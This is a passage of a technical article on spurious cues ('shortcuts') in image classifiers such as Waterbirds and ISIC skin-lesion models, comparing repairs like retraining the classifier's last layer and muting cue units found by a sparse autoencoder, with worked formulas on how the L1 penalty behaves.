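# Using sparse autoencoders to find and mute spurious-cue units in vision networks

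## Spurious cues, groups and the last layers of an image classifier

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one of a fixed set of labels. It learns from labelled examples, and any property of the pictures that predicts the label helps lower its error during training, even if that property has nothing to do with what the label means. A *spurious cue* (called a "shortcut" in many papers) is a property that predicts the label in the training data but does not make the label true. A *core feature* does bear on the label, such as the shape of the bird when the task is to tell kinds of bird apart. A classifier that relies on a spurious cue works well until it is given pictures in which the cue no longer predicts the label.

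Skin-cancer screening is a well-measured example. In the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) public archive of close-up photographs of skin lesions, nearly half of the benign images show a brightly coloured elliptical patch beside the lesion, and none of the malignant ones do. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, trained a standard network on these photographs, then cut patches out of benign images and pasted them into 361 malignant test images, clear of the lesion. The share of cancers the classifier caught fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. When they filled the same regions with synthetic skin instead, the large drops did not occur, so the drops came from the patch itself rather than from covering that part of the image.

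Nauta and colleagues dealt with the patches by painting them out of the training images and retraining, which is often impractical in medicine. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a repair that leaves the trained classifier's weights unchanged. They pass the classifier's internal activations through a sparse autoencoder, a second, small network that re-expresses them as a larger set of more specialised units, and switch off the units that respond to the cue.

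### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Ordinary test accuracy would never have revealed the patch problem, because the archive contains no malignant lesion with a patch for the classifier to get wrong. Researchers therefore sort images into *groups*, each containing all the images that share one label and one value of the cue, so two labels and two cue values make four groups. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) defines *worst-group accuracy* as the lowest test accuracy across the groups.

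The table lists the four groups in Waterbirds, a benchmark in which the label is the type of bird and the spurious cue is the background. The accuracies come from *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) and are for a classifier trained in the standard way, with no repair.

| Group | Training images | Test accuracy |
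|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.6% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 86.5% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 72.9% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 96.5% |

The average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training images, is 98.1%. The classifier mislabels more than a quarter of the waterbirds on land, but this barely lowers the average because that group makes up only 1.2% of the training set. Even mislabeling all of them would lower the average by at most 1.2 points.

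High accuracy on the training images doesn't rule out poor accuracy on some group of new images either. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a network that classified every Waterbirds training group perfectly. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group.

Both measures need some care in comparisons between papers. Sagawa and colleagues weight the average by training shares, which gives the 98.1% for the classifier in the table. Le and colleagues pool all the test images and report 91.2% for the same classifier. A plain mean over the four groups would be 88.9%. Ahsan and colleagues test on 100 images from each group, so their average is a plain mean, which will look lower than a share-weighted one even when the classifier does no worse on any group.

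The problem with worst-group accuracy is deciding which group counts as worst. Le and colleagues choose the group before the repair, taking the one on which the unrepaired classifier does worst. In their skin-lesion experiment, that group was malignant lesions without a patch, and a repair raised its accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8%. The same repair lowered accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%, which made them the new worst group. Ahsan and colleagues also choose the group beforehand for ISIC, using malignant lesions with a patch.

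### Three test beds

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the 4,795 training images, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the validation and test images, each type of bird appears equally often on both. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) and *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) list the group counts with land and water wrongly swapped in every group. The table above follows Sagawa and colleagues, who count 56 training images of waterbirds on land.

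The labels also have a small flaw. According to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), the original script matches species names inside longer words, so it labels the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee, both land species, as waterbirds because "Western" contains "tern". A bigger limitation is that newer networks barely need the repair. In *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025) report a worst-group accuracy of about 90% on Waterbirds for an unrepaired vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of small tiles). Ahsan and colleagues used two older convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, which leave more room for improvement.

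ISIC is the medical test bed. Some of its images contain coloured patches, also called band-aids, bandages or colour calibration charts. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) found that a standard network learns to treat them as a sign of a benign lesion. In the version that Ahsan and colleagues used, half of the benign images and 0.5% of the malignant ones show a patch. Kuhn and colleagues, to whom they refer for the details, give the counts as 1,000 benign and 10 malignant images, out of 2,000 training images per class.

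Those 10 are artificial, as are the malignant test images with patches, which Kuhn and colleagues made by pasting cut-out patches onto photographs of tumours in an image editor. The group that determines the ISIC score therefore consists of composites, and I would not attribute every error on them to a learned shortcut. One reason is that Nauta and colleagues found pasted patches cut their retrained classifier's detection of cancers from 83.9% to 51.2%, even though its training images contained no patches. They suspect that an unfamiliar object is enough to disrupt the prediction.

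CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is correlated with gender. Usually, the label is whether the hair is blond and the spurious cue is gender. In this set-up, 94% of the images labelled blond show women, and the smallest of the four training groups is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 images. Other studies swap the label and the cue. For example, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) uses a skewed training set of blonde women and non-blonde men, with gender as the label and hair colour as the shortcut. A unit that responds to blond hair is a core feature in the first set-up but should be removed in the second, so readers need to check which one a CelebA result uses.

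### The penultimate layer and the head

A classifier of this kind has two parts. The *feature extractor*, a long stack of layers, turns the image into a list of numbers. The last such list is the *penultimate layer*, and each number in it is the activation of one *neuron*. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 of them. The *head* is a single linear layer that turns the list into one score per class, called a *logit*. For class $c$, with activations $z_1, \dots, z_d$,

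$$\ell_c = b_c + \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_{c,j}\, z_j$$

where the weights $w_{c,j}$ and the constant $b_c$ are fixed once training ends. The class with the largest logit wins. With only two classes a single logit will do, and its sign gives the answer.

Here is a toy version with invented numbers. Suppose one neuron is at 1 when the lesion looks irregular, another is at 1 when a patch is present, both are otherwise at 0, and the logit for "malignant" is

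$$\ell = -1 + 2\,z_{\text{lesion}} - 3\,z_{\text{patch}}$$

An irregular lesion with no patch scores +1, so the model classifies it as malignant. Adding a patch lowers the score to −2, which changes the classification to benign. The lesion neuron responds to the lesion in both cases, but the patch term outweighs it in the second.

Something similar happens in real networks. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and got 73.8% accuracy on the worst group. When they showed the same network birds on a plain grey background, the figure was 93.7%. Even a network trained without any mismatched images went from 38.4% to 94%. The information about the bird had reached the penultimate layer, but the background outweighed it at the classification head.

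There are two ways to remove the patch term from the toy formula. Head retraining aims to change the term's weight from −3 to 0, while muting leaves the weight alone and forces $z_{\text{patch}}$ to 0. Both are easy here because the patch has its own neuron.

### Two standard repairs

Kirichenko and colleagues introduced deep feature reweighting (DFR), which keeps the feature extractor but replaces the head with one fitted by logistic regression on data with equal numbers from every group. This balanced set contains all the images from the smallest group in the validation set and an equal number drawn from each of the other groups. They fit the head ten times with fresh draws and average the resulting weights. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights can remove unneeded neurons from the new head, and its strength is the only setting to tune. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%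 on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA (hair colour as label), while the share-weighted average on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. DFR requires cue and class labels for every image in the balanced set, and Le and colleagues found signs that the patch still influences the retrained head.

Subsampling to equal groups (SUBG) changes the training data instead. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) describes the method, which keeps all of the smallest group, draws the same number of images at random from every other group, and discards the rest before training. Each type of bird then appears equally often on each background, so the background no longer predicts the label. On Waterbirds, this leaves only 224 of the 4,795 images, 56 from each of the four groups. Idrissi and colleagues still reached 89.1% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds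 group and 85.6% on the worst CelebA group with SUBG. The gain on Waterbirds was only 3.6 points, because their standard classifier, with its settings chosen for worst-group accuracy, already reached 85.5%. Unrepaired ResNet-50s range from 60.0% to 85.5% on the same benchmark across the papers by Sagawa, Le, Kirichenko, Idrissi and their colleagues, so a repair is best compared with the baseline in its own paper.

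Ahsan and colleagues compare their method with both repairs using only 25, 50, 100 or 200 labelled images per group. With 25 per group, DFR has to fit a head with 2,048 weights per class from a hundred images, which is hard. Their method uses the labels only to decide which units follow the cue, and in that setting it raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the worst ISIC group from 33.5% to 74.9%.

### The procedure in five steps

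1. Record. Run the training images through the finished classifier and store the penultimate activation vector of each one. This step needs no cue labels.

2. Train. Fit a sparse autoencoder to the stored vectors. Its first layer, the encoder, turns a vector into a larger set of *unit* activations, and its second, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from them. Training minimises the *reconstruction error*, the part of the vector that the autoencoder fails to rebuild, plus an *L1 penalty*, a cost proportional to the sum of the absolute unit activations. The penalty pushes most units to zero on any given image.

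3. Rank. Take a small set of images with a label for the cue, 1 if it is present and 0 if not. For each unit, compute the correlation between its activation and that label across the images, and sort the units from highest to lowest. The images can all come from one class, for example benign lesions with and without patches.

4. Mute. For every new image, set the top-ranked units to zero (1% of all units in the main experiments of Ahsan and colleagues) and let the decoder rebuild the activation vector from the rest.

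5. Classify. Feed the rebuilt vector to the original head, whose weights have not changed, and take the class with the largest logit.

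## What happens when the network's own neurons are muted

The simplest repair would find the penultimate-layer neurons that respond to the cue and set them to zero, which needs no autoencoder. This works if the cue has its own neurons, as the patch did in the toy classifier above, but fails to the extent that the cue and the core feature share neurons. In real networks, some neurons respond only to the cue, but many respond to both.

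### Neurons that carry more than one feature

A *polysemantic* neuron is one that several unrelated concepts activate, and muting it removes all of them at once. To see the damage, let $l$ be 1 if the lesion is irregular and $p$ be 1 if there is a patch, both otherwise 0, and suppose the toy network stores them mixed:

$$z_1 = l + 2p, \qquad z_2 = l + p, \qquad \ell = -1 - 5z_1 + 7z_2$$

Multiplying out gives $\ell = -1 + 2l - 3p$, so this network makes the same decisions as the earlier one. Muting $z_1$, the neuron that follows the patch more closely, changes the logit to $-1 + 7l + 7p$. A regular lesion with a patch then scores +6 and is classified as malignant. Muting $z_2$ instead leaves $-1 - 5l - 10p$, which is negative for every image, so the network never predicts malignancy. Both features can still be recovered from the pair, since $z_1 - z_2 = p$ and $2z_2 - z_1 = l$. A change of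 coordinates would therefore give the patch its own variable, which could be safely set to zero.

*Superposition* is harder to undo. Here the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. If a ruler in the photograph also raised both toy neurons, there would be three unknowns but only two activations, and no change of coordinates could separate all three. Sparse autoencoders rely on the fact that most features are absent from any one image, so an explanation that uses few directions is often the right one.

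Mixed neurons are also easy to miss with the common method of labelling a neuron by the images that activate it most. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained a small network to tell squares, ovals and hearts apart on data where squares tended to sit on the left. The six images with the highest "square" score were all large squares, with no sign of the position cue. Among six images that scored near zero, three were other shapes on the left. This was an output neuron in a network trained on synthetic data, so the result is a reason for caution about the labelling method but little evidence of how common mixed neurons are in the penultimate layer.

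### Dropping background neurons from a pretrained network

Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) tested neuron removal under close to ideal conditions in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*. They froze three pretrained networks and trained only a new linear head on Waterbirds. They had a mask for every training image marking which pixels belonged to the bird. For each neuron, they computed how strongly each pixel influenced it, then subtracted the average influence of the background pixels from that of the bird pixels to get a score. They kept only the neurons with the highest scores and trained the head on those.

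The head reached 60.2% on the worst group with all 2,048 neurons of a ResNet-50, and 67.7% with only the 100 most bird-centred neurons. Heads trained on data with balanced backgrounds reached 82.9%, which Darbinyan and colleagues treat as the ceiling. Discarding 95% of the neurons therefore closed about a third of the gap, with the cue's exact location known in every image.

Individual neurons in the ResNet-50 do separate background from bird to some extent, though. When Darbinyan and colleagues mixed all the coordinates with a random rotation and selected again, the top 300 gave only 55.8%, worse than no selection. RegNetY, another convolutional network, behaved similarly. But in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, keeping only the most bird-centred neurons made the results worse.

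Their next step was the change of coordinates. A linear encoder splits the activation vector $z$ into a part $z_y$ for the bird type, a part $z_c$ for the background and a part $z_n$ for everything else, and a linear decoder rebuilds $z$ from all three. Training minimises

$$L = \mathrm{CE}(\hat y, y) + \mathrm{CE}(\hat c, c) + 10\,\lVert \hat z - z \rVert + 50\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z_y, z_c)$$

The two CE terms are the errors in predicting the bird type $y$ from $z_y$ and the background $c$ from $z_c$. The third term is the reconstruction error, and HSIC measures the statistical dependence between $z_y$ and $z_c$. Bird type and background are correlated in the raw training set, so images from the rare groups were repeated until all four groups were equally large.

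A head trained on $z_y$ alone reached 78.7%, and 81.7% after Darbinyan and colleagues reduced $z_y$ to its 20 main directions of variation. That is close to the ceiling, which suggests that a linear map can undo much of the mixing on Waterbirds. The method requires a bird label and a background label for every training image. A head trained on the autoencoder's whole output, including the background part, also beat the baseline by 6 points, although re-expressing the same information should have changed little. Darbinyan and colleagues suspect that the encoder happens to lose some of the background information. Part of the 18.5-point gain may therefore come from lossy compression, and the same could be true of gains from any autoencoder placed in front of a classifier.

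### What a retrained head leaves behind

Refitting the head on balanced groups, as DFR does, improves accuracy much more than dropping neurons. In 2023, Le and colleagues used it to raise accuracy on waterbirds on land from 72.9% to 92.6%, and they used the same method to get the skin-lesion result in the previous section. On average, 96% of the weights in the refitted heads were zero on ISIC and 65% on Waterbirds, which suggests that DFR works largely by pruning neurons.

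The pruned neurons may not have carried the cue, because DFR's penalty on weight size pushes a neuron's weights to zero whenever the other neurons suffice, whatever that neuron responds to. In heatmaps of single neurons, Le and colleagues also saw some that responded only to the patch, some only to the lesion, and some to both. A mixed neuron highlighted the lesion when the picture had no patch and switched to the patch when there was one. DFR had kept some of these mixed neurons. The evidence was a handful of pictures, and Le and colleagues acknowledged that the heatmaps might be inaccurate.

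*An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025), published two years later by the same research group, defines a neuron's *spurious score* as the share of its highlighted image region that falls on the cue, averaged over 50 training images. In a ResNet-18 trained on ISIC, the scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. The researchers then removed neurons scoring above 0.7 from the head and left every other weight unchanged. This is the closest counterpart to muting sparse units in front of an unchanged head. Accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch, the group with the lowest accuracy, rose from 37% to 40%. Accuracy on every other group changed by at most two percentage points.

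The gain is so small partly because a threshold of 0.7 catches only the purest cue neurons. Many others had middling scores and responded mainly to the patch in some images and to the lesion in others. Muting those too would remove information about the lesion. Le and colleagues concluded that they could find some critical neurons but not a complete set, because they did not know how the neurons interact.

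The 2025 analysis also changes the earlier picture of DFR. On the same ResNet-18, DFR zeroed 80% of the head's weights and raised worst-group accuracy from 37% to 71%, but the average spurious score barely moved, from 0.40 to 0.39. That average should have dropped if DFR selectively removed cue neurons. Instead, most of its benefit seems to come from recombining the remaining neurons, including cue neurons. PruSC, which removes connections throughout the network, reached a similar 73% while lowering the average score to 0.18. Two repaired classifiers can therefore have nearly the same worst-group accuracy but retain very different amounts of the cue.

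In another experiment, Le and colleagues pruned more deeply, searching for the connections that encode patches and removing them. Afterwards the patch hardly mattered, and malignant lesions scored just under 50% with or without one. But malignant lesions without a patch had scored 57% before the pruning, so the removed connections had also been helping the network recognise cancer.

Cue neurons were even harder to identify in vision transformers. The average spurious score in a ViT-B/16 was 0.23 on ISIC and 0.14 on Waterbirds, with no clear set of neurons to mute. DFR still raised the model's worst-group accuracy on ISIC from 16% to 76%.

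### Evidence that muting neurons can work

Two methods from 2025 zero neurons and also retrain the head, with much better reported results. *NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) uses no cue labels. For each class and each neuron, it takes the median activation on misclassified images minus the median on correctly classified ones. If the difference is positive, high activation goes with mistakes, so the method zeroes the neuron. It then retrains the head on the original, skewed training set, with the classes balanced. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.2%, compared with 82.7% for the same retraining without the zeroing. On CelebA, with hair colour as the label, it was 83.1%, compared with 53.9%.

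These effects are large, but they don't show that the zeroed neurons carried only the cue. Zheng and colleagues state that a neuron generally mixes spurious and core components, and that their score is not meant to tell the two apart. The choice of scoring images also matters a lot. Using training images instead of validation images lowered the Waterbirds figure to 78.0%, which they attribute to the network having memorised patterns in its training data.

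Scaling the neurons' activations down worked less well than zeroing them in a CelebA variant that retrained the head on validation images. Zeroing gave 87.3% accuracy on the worst group. Scaling the same activations to a fifth of their size gave 71.5%, no better than the 73.0% with no suppression. This is probably because a head trained afterwards can undo the scaling by increasing its weights, but cannot recover an activation that has been set to zero. A fixed head cannot compensate in this way, so the result is not evidence against partial suppression when the head isn't retrained.

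He, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Erasing Spurious Correlations with Activations*, cut a neuron's link to individual classes, so that it can still contribute to the others. Their method, EvA, identifies suspect neurons in one of two ways. If a small unbiased set of images is available, they compare each neuron's activations on it with those on training images of the same class, and suspect the neurons whose distribution shifts most. Without such a set, they suspect the neurons that contribute most to the network's confidence. They reason that networks learn simple cues first and make very confident predictions from them. They then set the weights linking the suspect neurons to the class to zero and refit the rest.

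On Waterbirds with a ResNet-18, the version without unbiased images raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 81.3%. The version with them reached 86.7%, compared with 83.3% for DFR. He and colleagues also tested handwritten digits, with all the zeros red and all the ones green in the training set. On test digits with mixed colours, the ordinary network's answers matched the colour 92% of the time and the digit 56% of the time. After erasure, they matched the digit 97% of the time and the colour 51%, which is chance, so erasing and refitting can remove nearly all the influence of a cue as simple as colour.

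On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose slowly as He and colleagues erased more neurons, then fell steeply once they passed 50% in one version and 60% in the other. They think the drop begins when erasure starts to remove core features.

Comparing each result with the same procedure without muting separates the effect of muting neurons from the effect of training a new head. For EvA, that means comparing it with DFR.

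| Study | Network and data | Head | Worst group, no muting | Worst group, muting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues, 2025 | ResNet-18, ISIC | Unchanged | 37% | 40% |
| Le and colleagues, 2025 | ResNet-18, ISIC | Refitted on balanced groups | 51% | 56% |
| He and colleagues | ResNet-18, Waterbirds | Refitted on balanced groups | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| Darbinyan and colleagues | ResNet-50, Waterbirds | Trained on skewed data | 60.2% | 67.7% |
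| Zheng and colleagues | ResNet-50, Waterbirds | Refitted on skewed data | 82.7% | 92.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues | ResNet-50, CelebA | Refitted on skewed data | 53.9% | 83.1% |

Muting neurons adds 3 to 5 points when the head is unchanged or learns from balanced groups, and 7 to 29 points when it learns from skewed data. This makes sense because a head trained on skewed data will relearn the cue unless the cue neurons are muted. The comparison is rough, since the networks, datasets and selection rules all differ. In the only row with an unchanged head, muting neurons gained 3 points. In the ISIC result from the previous section, muting sparse units in front of an unchanged ResNet-50 head gained about 41 points, but the network and test images were different. A fair test would mute neurons and sparse units in the same network under the same rule, such as the one in *Steering CLIP's vision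 transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), which zeroes whatever is more active on average when the cue is present.

### A few critical neurons

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) traces the failures on small groups to a handful of neurons. The researchers zeroed one to three channels in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, choosing those with the largest weights or the largest gradients anywhere in the network. Training accuracy changed by up to 11.96 points on the two small groups and by at most 2.15 points on the two large groups.

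They explain this as memorisation, with the network using all its neurons for typical images and only a few to memorise the exceptions. Test accuracy supports this reading, because zeroing the same channels changed it by no more than about 2.5 points in any group. It also means that these are not cue neurons in the sense needed here, since muting them mostly makes the network forget particular training images of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, and does nothing to stop the background from influencing predictions on new images.

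The groups are also small. A shift of 11.96 points corresponds to 22 of the 184 landbirds on water, and the largest reported drop for waterbirds on land, 10.72 points, corresponds to six photographs. Memorisation also cannot fully explain this network's errors. It correctly classified only 47.8% of the landbirds on water in its training set, compared with 35.7% in the test set, so most of the failure was already present on the training images. You and colleagues did raise worst-group accuracy from 64.0% to 80.9%, but they did so by fine-tuning the whole network against a copy of itself with the critical neurons removed, not by muting alone.

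### No single layer holds the shortcut

All of these methods except PruSC and the work of You and colleagues act at the end of the network. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, asked how much of the problem arises there. They divided four architectures into six blocks each, with the head as the last block, and trained them separately on clean data, where the background is unrelated to the bird, and on skewed data. For a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, the average error on clean test images was 2.1% after clean training and 18.2% after skewed training. To find which blocks account for the difference, they also trained hybrids in which some blocks learned from clean images and the others from skewed ones.

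No single block explained all of the extra error in any architecture. When only the head was trained on skewed images and the blocks before it on clean ones, almost none of the extra error appeared (between 0% and 0.6% on Waterbirds). The layers before the head make the background so easy to use, and in the ResNet-18 their contributions grew steadily with depth. In the reverse setup, with the head trained on clean images and the blocks on skewed ones, 67% to 80% of the extra error went away. The remaining 20% to 33% came from earlier layers that had stopped representing the bird well enough.

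Those shares come from an extreme setting, in which 127 of every 128 training images followed the skew. When Tsoy and Konstantinov lowered this to 15 in 16 on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday images, the share of the damage that a clean head could repair fell from 81% to 64%. Waterbirds usually has a similar skew, 95%, so a clean head may repair less of the damage there too.

Muting at the penultimate layer can in principle block the cue no matter which earlier layer picked it up, because the cue reaches the head only through that layer. But muting cannot restore details of the bird that earlier layers dropped, and it cannot correct a head that gives the bird too little weight. This second limitation may matter more than it seems. In the simplified linear model that Zheng and colleagues analyse, muting with retraining leaves the overall weight on the cue unchanged, and all the improvement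 comes from a better weight on the core feature. A method that keeps the original head cannot improve in this way.

How much useful information is lost when neurons are muted depends on the network. In the grey-background test by Kirichenko and colleagues, the original head performed well enough once the background was removed from the picture. Muting neurons has not removed the background as cleanly while keeping all of the network's information about the bird.

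## Training the sparse autoencoder and what the L1 penalty does

Muting units can work better than muting neurons only if the autoencoder represents the cue in separate units, but training doesn't specify which directions belong to the cue. The L1 penalty can make units more specialised than neurons, but it also favours units that combine features which usually appear together, as a spurious cue and the features of its associated class usually do.

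### The training procedure

The autoencoder trains on one penultimate-layer vector $x_i$, with $d$ coordinates, for each of the $M$ training images. It does not use the images themselves or their labels.

The encoder turns a vector $x$ into a *code* $h$, a list of $H$ unit activations, and the decoder turns the code back into a vector $\hat{x}$:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_{j=1}^{H} h_j\, u_j$$

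Here $W_e$ is a table of encoder weights, and $b_e$ is a list of constants, one per unit. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so unit activations are never negative. Each unit $j$ has a direction $u_j$ in activation space, and the set of directions $u_1, \dots, u_H$ is the *dictionary*. The decoder adds the same constant vector $b_d$ for every image.

Training adjusts the encoder weights, the directions and the constants to lower the following loss:

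$$L = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{H} |h_{ij}|$$

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, averaged over images. The second is the L1 penalty, in which $h_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $j$ on image $i$. The number $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and the size of the code.

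Ahsan and colleagues use an autoencoder with one encoder layer and one decoder layer, and set λ = 0.7. They repeat everything, including the autoencoder training, with three random seeds. They don't name an activation function, though ReLU is the standard choice.

They also never give a number for $H$, saying only that the new space has more dimensions than the old one. The README in their code repository doesn't give one either, and refers readers to separate training scripts for each network and dataset. This omission matters because their main experiments mute 1% of all units, so the number muted depends on $H$. With twice as many units as a ResNet-50 has neurons, 1% would be 41 units. With 64 times as many, the ratio in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, it would be 1,311.

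The size of the dictionary also matters because the training sets are small. Waterbirds provides only 4,795 vectors. If there are more units than vectors, training can lower both terms of the loss by giving individual images their own units, which would not represent water in general. The CLIP study trained some autoencoders on the much larger ImageNet, and enlarged Waterbirds with rotated, cropped, mirrored and higher-contrast copies. Ahsan and colleagues mention no such step.

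### How the penalty changes one activation

The effect of L1 is easiest to work out when the directions $u_j$ all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another (an *orthonormal* dictionary). Fix the dictionary and look for the best non-negative code for a single image. Let $a_j$ be the projection of $x - b_d$ on direction $u_j$, meaning how much of that direction the vector contains. Expanding the square gives

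$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j h_j \;=\; \lVert x - b_d\rVert^2 + \sum_j \left(h_j^2 - 2a_j h_j + \lambda h_j\right)$$

Each unit has its own separate term in the sum, so the best value for one doesn't depend on the others. The derivative of a term is $2h_j - 2a_j + \lambda$, which is zero at $h_j = a_j - \lambda/2$. If that is negative, the best allowed value is zero. The best code is therefore

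$$h_j^{*} = \max\left(0,\; a_j - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

With λ = 0.7, the L1 penalty lowers every activation by 0.35, or to zero if it is smaller than that, so weaker features lose a larger share of their size. A projection of 5 becomes 4.65 (a 7% loss), a projection of 1 becomes 0.65 (a 35% loss), and a projection of 0.3 becomes 0.

The penalty is meant to zero weak activations so that each image has a short list of active units. It also reduces the stronger activations, an unwanted side effect known as *shrinkage*. *Addressing feature suppression in SAEs* (2024) measured shrinkage in autoencoders trained on six layers of Pythia-70m, a small language model. In five of the layers, the rebuilt vectors were on average only 84% to 89% as long as the originals. The researchers then froze the encoder, gave each unit an adjustable scaling factor, and trained the decoder further without the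 penalty. This cut the squared error by 9% and recovered 24% of the text-prediction accuracy that the language model had lost when it ran on rebuilt vectors.

The measurements don't fully match the formula. Under the formula, how often a feature occurs should make no difference, but in the experiment, units that were active more often needed more scaling up, with a correlation of 0.79 between the scaling factor and the logarithm of frequency. Real dictionaries have far more directions than dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles and the units interfere with one another.

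Shrinkage matters for the repair because the unchanged head takes the rebuilt vector as input. In the toy classifier from the first section, the logit for "malignant" was $-1 + 2z_{\text{lesion}} - 3z_{\text{patch}}$, and an irregular lesion without a patch scored +1. If shrinkage reduces the lesion activation from 1 to 0.65, the score drops to +0.3. With any λ above 1, the activation falls below 0.5 and the lesion is classified as benign, even though no units have been muted. The constant $b_d$ can offset some of this on average, but not for each individual image.

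Features below the threshold end up in the reconstruction error, which this procedure doesn't pass to the head. A faint patch would therefore be lost before any muting, which helps, but so would a faint sign of cancer. This is an example of the lossy compression that Darbinyan and colleagues suspected in their own autoencoder.

### Why λ cannot be compared between papers

The threshold of λ/2 depends on how a paper writes its loss. *Addressing feature suppression in SAEs* divides the squared error by the number of dimensions, 512, and uses a coefficient of 0.002. Multiplying the whole loss by 512 puts it in the form used by Ahsan and colleagues, with λ = 1.02 and a threshold of 0.51. Its penalty is therefore stronger than their 0.7 if the activations have the same scale, even though 0.002 is 350 times smaller. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability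 in Sparse Autoencoders*, put a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, which doubles the effect of any given λ.

The activations usually don't have the same scale, either. Multiplying every vector by 10 multiplies the projections by 10 but doesn't change the threshold, so far fewer activations become zero. Chaudhry and colleagues avoid this by rescaling every vector to length 1. On such vectors λ = 0.7 would be drastic, because the squared projections on an orthonormal dictionary add up to at most 1, so no more than eight units could exceed the threshold of 0.35 on any image.

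Ahsan and colleagues don't describe any rescaling, and they use λ = 0.7 for both AlexNet and ResNet-50, although that could easily be a mild penalty in one network and a severe one in the other. The error term is also ambiguous, because they call it a mean squared error but write it as a sum over coordinates. If their code averages the error over the 2,048 coordinates of a ResNet-50 but sums the penalty over units, λ = 0.7 would be equivalent to λ = 1,434 in the printed formula, and probably no unit would be active. Their results rule out that combination, but others are possible, so anyone rebuilding the method from the paper alone will have to tune λ from scratch.

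The average number of active units per image, often written L0, is more useful to report because it means the same thing regardless of the loss function. Ahsan and colleagues don't report it.

### Fixed-length directions and dead units

Training can lower the L1 penalty without switching off any units. If it doubles the length of a direction $u_j$ and halves the activation $h_j$, the product $h_j u_j$ and the reconstruction stay the same, but the unit's penalty is halved. Repeating this could push the total penalty close to zero. The usual fix is to reset every direction to length 1 after each training step, as Chaudhry and colleagues do. Ahsan and colleagues don't mention a constraint of this kind, and without one, the penalty in their autoencoder might weaken as training goes on.

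The other common problem is a *dead unit*, one that is inactive on every image. ReLU outputs zero for any negative input, and small changes to that input don't change the output. A unit whose input is negative on every training image therefore gets no gradient, which training needs to adjust the unit's encoder weights, so it stays off permanently. The L1 penalty makes dead units more likely because it pushes activations down. In *Addressing feature suppression in SAEs*, between 6 and 422 of the 2,048 units were dead, depending on the layer.

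For muting, dead units are mostly wasted capacity, but they also complicate the ranking. A dead unit's activation never varies, so its correlation with the cue is undefined and the ranking code has to handle it separately. Dead units also count towards the total from which Ahsan and colleagues take their 1%.

Researchers have revived dead units by resetting their weights or by adding an artificial gradient that reaches inactive units (*ghost gradients*, which the CLIP study used). Chaudhry and colleagues think these methods treat only a symptom. In their analysis, when several directions are similar, a tiny change in the input can switch the best code from one set of units to another, and a single encoder layer is too simple to reproduce these jumps. They instead add a second penalty, on the squared activations, which makes the best code change more smoothly. They also relax the L1 penalty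 for units that are regularly active, which reduces shrinkage.

They tested this on synthetic data with 1,024 known directions. When the directions were very similar, their method still left about 41% of the units dead, while TopK, a widely used alternative to L1, left over 95% dead at typical settings. When the directions were unrelated, all the methods worked reasonably well. Nobody has measured how similar the directions are in the penultimate layer of a Waterbirds or ISIC classifier, so it is hard to say which case such a classifier is closer to.

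### Which features L1 separates and which it merges

Suppose the features "bird" and "water" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and each has strength 1 when present. For now, we ignore shrinkage and count only the total activation needed for a perfect reconstruction.

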